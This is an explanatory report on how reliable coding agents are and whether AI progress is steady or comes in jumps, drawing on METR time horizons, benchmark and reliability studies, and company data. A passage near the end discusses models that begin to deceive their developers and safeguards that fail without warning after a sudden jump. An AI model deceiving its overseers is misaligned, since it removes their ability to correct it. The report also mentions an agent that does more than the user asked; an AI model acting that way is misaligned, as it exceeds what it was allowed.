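# The pace of AI progress and the chance of a sudden breakthrough in the reliability of coding agents

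## What would count as a sudden breakthrough in the reliability of coding agents?

A coding agent is a program that writes, runs and repairs software with little supervision. Its core is a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, the model can only suggest code for a person to copy. The software around the model, called the scaffold, turns it into an agent by giving it tools to open files, edit them and run commands, and by running it in a loop. At each step, the model reads the request and the current state of the project and picks an action, then the scaffold carries out the action and feeds the result back as text. If a test fails, the result includes the error message, so the model can try to fix its mistake. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or uses up its allowance of time or text.

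Coding agents have improved fast, but they still fail often enough that someone has to check their work. Some people expect one large advance to make this checking unnecessary, while others expect many smaller advances to do so gradually. Judging between these views requires knowing what a large advance would look like in the data, which depends on how researchers measure agents.

A sudden improvement could in principle come from a better scaffold as well as from a better model. *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress and the path to general agents*, a September 2025 essay in the Interconnects newsletter, found wide gaps between three products (Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot) even when all three ran on the same model.

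Developers train the model itself in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, it learns programming languages and common libraries by predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. In the second, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. An RL environment is one such task together with its tools and automatic scoring.

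RL suits code because a set of tests is easy to run and gives a clear result. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That article summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, prompted by an update from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks, including designing new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

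### How a benchmark produces a score

Researchers also rely on automatic checking. The best-known benchmark for coding agents is SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023. It contains 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from twelve open-source Python projects, all of which human programmers had already resolved. An agent receives the text of a report or request and a copy of the project from before the fix, and it has to produce a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

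A grading program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group, hidden from the agent, failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it shows whether the agent solved the problem. The second group passed both before and after the fix, so it shows whether the agent broke something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of problems it resolves. A patch can pass and still be clumsy or insecure, since tests check only what their writers thought of. The bigger problem for measuring reliability is that a single percentage doesn't separate it from capability.

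Two agents can have the same average success rate, the usual measure of capability, and still be very different to work with. Suppose both score 90%, but Agent A succeeds in nine runs out of ten on every task, while Agent B solves the same nine tasks out of ten on every run and never solves the tenth. B's user eventually learns which kind of task not to give it and can trust it with the rest. A's user can't do this, because any run on any task might fail.

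Repeated attempts show the difference between the two. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent run, its probability of succeeding at least once in k attempts, written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its probability of succeeding in all k, written pass^k, is pᵏ. For A, with p = 0.9 and ten attempts, at least one success is almost certain, but ten out of ten has a probability of only about 35%. For B, both probabilities stay at 90% however many attempts it gets. A is the better choice if one success is enough, as when tests can pick out the good attempt from ten. But if an agent makes ten changes a day to a live system without supervision, all ten need to succeed.

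METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. So it could do roughly two thirds of them at least once, but only about one third every time. Consistency over repeated runs is one part of reliability. A reliable agent also performs steadily when the task changes slightly, and its failures are predictable and limited. Researchers have split reliability into twelve metrics.

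### Measuring agents in hours

A percentage on a fixed set of tasks stops being informative once agents solve nearly all of them. METR therefore reports a time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its hundred-odd software tasks and records how long they take, then runs the agent six times on every task. It fits a curve to the results to estimate the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon, which is shorter, is where it crosses 80%. The hours measure a task's difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since an agent that completes a two-hour task is typically several times faster than a person. The human testers are also new to each task, so a two-hour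 task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who knows the project might need much less.

The 80% horizon is closer than the 50% horizon to what people mean by reliability, but it is still an average. One task in five fails, and the curve does not distinguish an agent like A from an agent like B. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and could be distorted by a few broken ones. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons do. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has checked it, and a breakthrough in reliability might break the pattern, with the 99% horizon growing much faster than the 50% horizon.

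The horizon's doubling time has been about four months for recent models. The estimate depends somewhat on the tasks used to measure it. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a forum post, reports that the doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026.

### The size of a jump

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) defines a discontinuity in a way that also works well for coding agents. A discontinuity, or trend break, occurs when one advance pushes a measure of progress substantially above what an extrapolation of past progress would predict. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. In 2007, for example, the best rating on a long-running list of chess programs rose by a little over five years' worth of progress.

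AI Impacts leaves out cases where a measure rises from zero, because this arithmetic makes the first step in any new series infinitely large. The exclusion is useful here because the first agent to finish a week-long project will make news but need not break the trend if earlier agents were already finishing projects of three or four days.

AI Impacts finds that technologies rarely jump ahead by more than about ten years' worth of progress. Time horizons grow too fast for that threshold to be useful. With a four-month doubling time, ten years contains thirty doublings, a factor of about a billion, which would take an agent from three-hour tasks to tasks of several hundred thousand years. One year is a more sensible unit. It contains three doublings, which multiply the horizon by eight.

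The best public models had an 80% horizon of roughly 3 hours in early 2026. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. A one-year step would raise a 3-hour horizon to about 24 hours, or three full working days, in a single release.

From that starting point, the present trend could continue, or it could steepen without any sudden jump. Alternatively, progress could jump once and then resume at the old rate from a higher level. The table shows the result of each scenario in hours of human working time. The figures are arithmetic, not forecasts, and this is especially true of the last column.

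| 80% time horizon | At the start | After 4 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues (doubles every 4 months) | 3 | 6 | 24 | 192 |
| Trend steepens (doubles every 2 months) | 3 | 12 | 192 | about 12,300 |
| One-year step at the start, then the old rate | 24 | 48 | 192 | about 1,500 |

After twelve months, the steeper trend and the step both reach 192 hours, so someone who looked only at the start and end of that year could not tell which had happened. With a step, the whole surprise comes on the first day, whereas a steeper trend looks almost the same as the old one at first and then moves steadily further above it.

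*METR Time Horizons*, another forum post, estimates that the trend has already steepened, with the horizon growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. At that rate it doubles about every three and a half months instead of every seven and a half. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would also count as a steeper trend. AI Impacts points out that each round would be only a little faster than the last, so the loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, although it could come to look like one.

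It can be hard to tell a change in the rate of progress from a one-time jump, even with good data. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that helps to build its successors) that METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal records in 2026 and found that the trend in the company's test scores became about twice as steep around October 2025. METR's range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who had data only on the public models could have argued for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. That explanation no longer fitted once METR plotted the unreleased models as well.

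### Why every release looks like a step

Companies release a new model every few months and nothing changes in between, so even a smooth trend rises in steps when plotted by date. Some of this comes from the choice of axis. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on AI safety, notes that the jump usually credited to the Go-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero is much less pronounced when skill is plotted against the effort spent on learning instead of the date. A breakthrough should therefore be measured by how far a release exceeds the level that the trend would have reached by that date.

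Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 5 hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. At a four-month doubling time, that increase would take about five months, so Opus 4.6 was about two and a half months ahead of the trend. Measured against the older doubling time of seven months, it was about six months ahead. The size of a jump therefore depends on which past trend one extrapolates, and AI Impacts openly uses judgement to choose it.

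A worse problem was that METR's tasks had become too easy to tell the best models apart. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have barely improved on its predecessor or been a full year ahead of the four-month trend, which would be a break of the size given in the table. Usually only later releases can show whether such a jump is real, because if it is, they should stay above the old trend line.

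A jump on METR's tasks would also have to carry over to ordinary work. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of agents, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeeded on 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 46% in October. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Low levels like these are compatible with any of the three outcomes. But a release that broke the trend on METR's tasks without changing the trend in the workplace figures would be hard to call a breakthrough in reliability. Conversely, a small gain may take agents past a threshold of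 usefulness and feel like a jump to the people who use them, even if every measure stays on trend.

### What depends on the answer

A steady trend makes it easy for a company to plan its staffing. The company has about a year before agents go from three-hour pieces of work to three-day pieces, which is enough time to move people from writing code to specifying and reviewing it. A steeper trend gives less notice, though a company that tracks the rate of progress still gets some, while a sudden step gives none. But preparing for a step that never comes can also harm the company if it stops hiring programmers and then finds that its agents still need checking.

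Testers worry that a sudden breakthrough would be hard to measure, because any set of tasks covers a limited range of difficulty. From May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A jump from 3 hours to 24 in one release would have put an agent beyond the range METR could measure reliably, at the time when people most wanted a good measurement.

This distinction is debated most in relation to safeguards. *Continuity Assumptions* argues that continuous progress will produce intermediate systems, such as models that have begun to deceive their developers but are still bad at it. Developers who test for such behaviour throughout training can learn from those models, and can slow down or stop when progress accelerates. A true step skips the intermediate systems, so safeguards that worked before it may fail after it without warning. But fast continuous progress also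 reduces the time available to respond. Rodriguez makes this point about AI that helps to build its successors, where each faster round leaves less time to verify that the new model is safe before it starts work on the next.

One reader of the essay objected that if an AI went from a small child's intelligence to far beyond any human's within 24 hours, its progress would be technically continuous, but the continuity would help no one. The reply was that a developer with fast enough monitoring could still halt the training run partway. That may be right for a laboratory that controls the run, but it does little for the companies that use the finished model. If they need six months to retrain their reviewers, they will be almost as unprepared for an eightfold gain spread over six weeks as for one that arrives overnight.

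## How reliable are coding agents, and how fast is that changing?

Coding agents fail much less often than they did two years ago, but they still fail at most long pieces of real work. On METR's tests, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time has grown about as fast since 2023 as the length they complete 50% of the time. A study that measured consistency directly found much less improvement, at least in models up to mid-2026. Inside AI companies, agents do far worse than their benchmark scores suggest.

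### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026), evaluates AI agents as aviation regulators evaluate systems, by how they fail as well as how often. The team scored 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with a broken tool or a reworded request. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

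Neither of the team's two benchmarks tests coding. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and then changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. The team used 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 from τ-bench, leaving out 24 τ-bench tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

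Each agent attempted every task five times. The team then reworded each instruction in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as the names and formats of the data that tools returned. The team also asked the agent after each task how confident it was in its result.

Outcome consistency is the metric closest to the everyday meaning of reliability. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time on a task scores 0, because its result is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because its user knows what will happen.

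This formula gives the two agents from the previous section different scores, although both succeed 90% of the time on average. Agent A, which might fail at any task, scores 0.64, and Agent B, which always fails the same task and solves the rest, scores 1.

The formula also has a drawback as a measure of progress. If a new model solves a task half the time and its predecessor never solved it, the score for that task drops from 1 to 0, even though most users would welcome the change. A generation of models that starts to solve hard tasks occasionally can lose as much consistency on those as it gains on easier ones. Agents may therefore have become more useful even if the score is flat.

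Five attempts is also a small sample. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would average about 0.2 instead of 0, because five attempts can't split evenly and often split four to one. Agent A would average 0.71. The measured scores therefore make inconsistent agents look somewhat more consistent than they are.

The other consistency metrics compare the actions an agent takes on each run, their order, and how much time and money it uses. The robustness metrics are ratios. An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 72% with reworded instructions scores 0.9, and so does one that falls from 40% to 36%.

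Predictability includes calibration and discrimination, which are easy to confuse. An agent is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that claims 80% confidence in everything and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which of its results to check. Programmers with twenty patches to review need discrimination most, because it would let them read the doubtful ones and skip the rest.

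Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability with equal weights. They leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a very high average.

### Two years of small gains

Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose considerably. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents can behave consistently more easily on τ-bench because its customer-service tasks are more structured, though they allow for other explanations. Models from all three companies had similar reliability scores, so no company seems to have found a way to improve reliability that the others lack.

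Progress was uneven across the twelve metrics. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, and the newest models broke the airline desk's rules much less often than older ones. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well.

Outcome consistency stayed low, even in the newest models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Many models were still sensitive to wording. An agent could recover from a broken tool but fail when the user phrased the same request differently.

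Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a larger model has more ways of solving a task and so varies more between runs. The consistency formula may also contribute, since a small model gets full marks for consistency on a task it always fails. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

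Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration and safety improved because developers deliberately trained for them. If so, the same approach might improve consistency, and a company that worked out how to do it could make rapid gains from a low starting point. But nobody has shown that consistency is as easy to train as calibration, and companies already have strong commercial reasons to try training for it.

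Such a breakthrough might barely change the study's overall score. Outcome consistency makes up one ninth of that score (a third of the consistency group, which is a third of the total), so raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 would add less than 0.05. Someone who wants an agent to work unattended should look at the individual metrics instead, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend.

It is also unclear how well the findings apply to code. A coding agent can run tests and correct itself, which should make its results more consistent than answers to questions about the web. But coding tasks can be much longer, which gives the agent more chances to make mistakes. The team used one scaffold for each benchmark, and a different scaffold might have changed the results. The team also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice where it could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

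The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the evidence on their successors is thin. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in a benchmark of spreadsheet and report analysis correctly on all five attempts. It is good that a company now publishes such a figure, but it is hard to interpret without the average success rate. If all the questions were equally hard, the model would need to be right about 91% of the time to get this result. If it instead always solved 62.5% of them and never solved the others, it would be perfectly consistent.

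Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes the same model as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants and prone to doing more than the user asked. Repeated runs wouldn't reveal these faults. The description is based on users' impressions rather than measurements, but it suggests that a more capable model can be harder to rely on than the one before it.

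### Tasks that agents complete four times out of five

METR's best-known figures are for tasks that agents complete half the time. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate doesn't address reliability at all, and he would like to see results at 95% or 99%. METR's 80% horizon is closer to that standard. The table shows the 80% and 50% horizons for four models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
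|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | about 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 minutes | about 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | about 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | at least 4 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. METR measured Opus 4.5 on an older set of tasks and later lowered the 50% figure for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours. The 4-hour value for Mythos Preview is Naam's reading of METR's chart.

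From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew almost 400-fold in three years, doubling about every four months. The growth was uneven. When Opus 4.5 came out, it had the longest 50% horizon METR had ever recorded, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For a while, then, agents were getting better at long tasks without becoming more reliable at short ones.

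The 80% horizon then rose from 27 minutes with Opus 4.5 to 4 hours with Mythos Preview, just over three doublings in less than half a year. A four-month doubling time would have produced at most one and a half. Measured from Opus 4.5, reliability therefore appears to have jumped at least six months ahead of its trend. But a trend line that started at GPT-4 and doubled every four months would have passed 4 hours by then, so the same data could also show a stall followed by a recovery. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, which makes it even harder to tell which interpretation is right.

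The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that each doubling of human working time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

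If Fithian is right, some of the growth in the 80% horizon between 2023 and 2025 required little improvement in the models, because it fell in the range where longer tasks are barely harder. The growth from half an hour to 4 hours would then be more impressive. A modest improvement in a model could also produce an apparent jump in its time horizon, if the jump crossed that range.

A time horizon also applies only to the kind of task it was measured on. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. This weakness affects coding agents too, since an agent building a website may have to look at the page to notice a misplaced button.

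### Code that passes the tests and still gets rejected

METR counts a task as done when an automatic check passes, but a software project also needs code that its maintainers (the developers who decide which changes to accept) are willing to merge. To study this difference, METR gave an agent real requests for changes in its *Research Update* (2025), hid the tests from it, and then read one of its patches per task to judge whether a project could merge it without much further work.

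The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a later and larger METR study in which maintainers judged the code themselves. Four maintainers from three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The AI patches came from five models on SWE-bench Verified, a selected set of SWE-bench problems. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet from mid-2024, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from the second half of 2025.

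The study also included human-written patches that the projects had already adopted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, to avoid holding agents to a standard that human programmers don't meet either. If the maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

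Even after the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some damaged other parts of the code, and a meaningful share didn't fix the problem. That last failure is the worst kind for users who rely on tests instead of reading the code, because they get no sign that anything is wrong.

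Successive models failed in different ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more basic errors in its work. With Claude 4 Opus, the complaints shifted from broken code to working code that was badly written, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved how well the code was written. GPT-5 did significantly worse than the Anthropic models.

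METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes by the automatic check and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' judgement. These estimates are shaky because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, so METR had to extrapolate.

If horizons double every four months, agents would make up a sixfold gap in ten or eleven months. Joel Becker, one of METR's researchers on the study, argues that even tenfold gaps close fast at the current pace. His argument assumes that the two measures grow at the same rate. In the study, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score. METR regards this result as statistically weaker than the others, but if it holds, the gap between the two measures is widening each year.

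The conditions were partly unfair to the agents, which had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer can revise a patch after criticism. METR also thinks better instructions might have narrowed the gap. But it relaxed the projects' testing requirements for the agents. Every model in the study is now at least a year old, so the study is better evidence of how misleading automatic tests can be than of how good agents are today.

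### Research tasks inside OpenAI

More recent figures on real work come from OpenAI, which tracks how often agents finish its researchers' tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

This is fast progress. Agents did better in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The change looks less dramatic in the failure rates, which fell from 77% to 54% on the shorter tasks and from 87% to 65% on the longer ones. If a researcher hands an agent an afternoon's work, it will probably still need attention.

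On the two-to-four-hour tasks, agents went from about 0.3 successes for every failure to about 0.85. If that ratio nearly tripled again in the following seven months, the success rate would reach about 70% in May 2027. Agents would still fail three tasks in ten, but they would have improved a lot in just over a year without a sudden jump.

Success rates depend heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. In broader categories, agents completed 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks between August and October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Coding agents did better at several things other than writing code, probably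 because a summary or a report on a training run can be slightly wrong and still be useful, whereas code for a complex system has to work with the rest of that system.

OpenAI's figures may be biased because its researchers choose which tasks to give to agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that they have been handing over more complex and longer-running work as the agents improve. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, so the figures may understate the improvement. But researchers presumably also withhold tasks they expect agents to fail, which would make the agents look more reliable than they are.

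Checking the results also takes work. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. A user can lose days to a hidden error if other work builds on it, compared with a few minutes when an agent stops and reports that it failed.

OpenAI's researchers still use coding agents heavily. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. People who can judge the results themselves evidently find agents valuable at a success rate of around 50%. The same agent would be useless for a job that nobody checks, which is why Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents should be held to a higher standard of reliability the more independently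 they work.

### Tasks without a clear right answer

Agents do worst on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. No model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee (see the previous section), and in the tests by Kinniment and colleagues, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful.

But the designs were getting better. According to Newsroom America, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. The bar must therefore be lower than the standard METR's own researchers would want for designs they use. In another METR task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

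Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish. Human experts have to read and score every answer, which is slow, and they may disagree. A sudden improvement in agents' judgement could therefore go unnoticed for some time, even if it mattered more to users than another doubling of the time horizon. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the Princeton study, welcomed METR's new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

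### Why benchmarks and real work differ

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses the figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are misleading. Naam starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon has doubled with each gain of about five points on the index. Naam uses this pattern to estimate the length of tasks that current models should complete 80% of the time, then compares the estimate with the tasks on which agents inside the two companies actually reach 80% success.

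The benchmark estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. His figures for real work are 16 and 9 minutes, so the benchmark estimates would be roughly nine and six hours. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, was off by a factor of more than 100.

Part of this gap comes from different ways of measuring task length. METR's human testers are new to each project, and Naam acknowledges that someone who already knows the code can be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers presumably estimate how long a task would take one of their own colleagues. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap would shrink from factors of 33 and 41 to about three and four. At a four-month doubling time, agents would close that smaller gap in seven or eight months, compared with about twenty months without the correction.

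The rest of the gap probably comes from the tasks themselves. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that, by METR's own description, few of its original tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource, and none involves other agents. Real tasks also depend on one another, and sometimes nobody is sure at the start what needs doing. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) adds that people may not agree afterwards on whether the work was good.

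METR's choice of tasks may affect the slope of its curve as well as its height. In its note on time horizons, METR says it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. This makes sense for a benchmark, since researchers can't compare models using a test that they all fail. But it probably favours the kinds of task on which agents are about to improve, while a random sample of a company's work would include many on which they aren't improving.

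Naam's most important claim is that agents' performance on real work is falling further behind their performance on benchmarks. He argues this because the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than you would expect from the benchmarks. If real work lagged by a fixed factor instead, agents would still reach the benchmark level, only later.

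OpenAI's published success rates provide a rough test of this. The kind of curve METR uses also fits OpenAI's two groups of tasks. The last two rows of the table are calculated from that curve, not measured.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 h 10 min |
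| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon for real work doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon barely changed. If the estimate is accurate, Naam is right about reliability but wrong about capability, which has improved almost as fast on real work as on the benchmarks.

The 80% figures are fragile, however, because they lie far outside the range of the data. If agents had succeeded on 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 36 minutes instead of 16. The odd implication that doing worse on long tasks means doing better on short ones shows how much the answer depends on the slope between two points. Naam's own estimate for OpenAI, which he corrected for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, is also 16 minutes, but the agreement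 may be a coincidence.

At OpenAI, agents seem to complete much longer tasks than before half the time, but hardly longer ones 80% of the time. If this pattern is real, it is evidence against the assumption that horizons at different success rates rise together, which METR makes about the 99% horizon. A company waiting for agents it can leave unsupervised would then learn little from the 50% horizon, even if it rises steeply.

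## Has progress in AI come steadily or in jumps?

Progress has been mostly steady since 2019, but from about 2024 the best models improved roughly twice as fast as before. They may also have jumped once when the faster trend began. Researchers disagree about when the change came and how much of it was a jump. Much larger jumps have occurred in other technologies, and perhaps twice in AI over the past twenty years. With so few cases, we can only roughly estimate how often to expect one.

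### The two longest records

METR's 50% time horizons go back to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The main alternative, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), covers more than software but starts later. ECI scores only have meaning in comparison with two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table gives both measures for models that were at or near the frontier when they came out.

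| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | about 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | – | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours | 150 |
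| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | 167 |

The last time horizon in the table is the roughest estimate. METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, listed in the table as 40 hours.

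The best models' time horizon grew from 2 seconds to 40 hours in seven and a half years, which is about sixteen doublings. The doublings did not come evenly. The longest horizon stayed at 4 minutes from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, then rose tenfold in the nine months to o1. Over that whole period it doubled about every six months, close to the seven-month doubling time before GPT-4. The progress to o1 therefore looks like a jump when measured from Claude 3 Opus, but not when measured from GPT-4.

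Every published doubling time depends on which models the analyst includes. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) compared three periods in August. METR (2026) calculated two more figures in January, on a larger set of tasks, and Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months from the November update.

| Models included | Date of estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
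|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 only | August 2025 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| All since 2023 | January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| All since 2024 | January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Recent models, longer tasks | November 2026 | about 110 days | 10 times |

The estimates of yearly growth differ by a factor of five. They are mostly higher for later starting dates, as they would be if growth had sped up, but the November figure is lower than METR's fastest estimate from January. If growth were still speeding up on this measure, the newest figure would probably be the highest. The comparison is rough, though, because the tasks changed and the 89-day estimate covered only two years of models.

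Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump. The figures for 2026 are consistent with that. GPT-6 Astra came out a little over nine months after Claude Opus 4.5. In that time, the horizon would have grown from 5 hours to about 13 at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. It would have reached about 25 hours if it had doubled every four months. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours, the model was two or three months ahead of the faster trend. That lead is well short of a year's progress in one release, and the uncertainty about "a work week" could account for all of it.

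### How far to trust the horizons

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide because METR had too few tasks hard enough to show where the model's success rate fell to 50%. Lee quotes David Rein, a METR researcher, on the newest results: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

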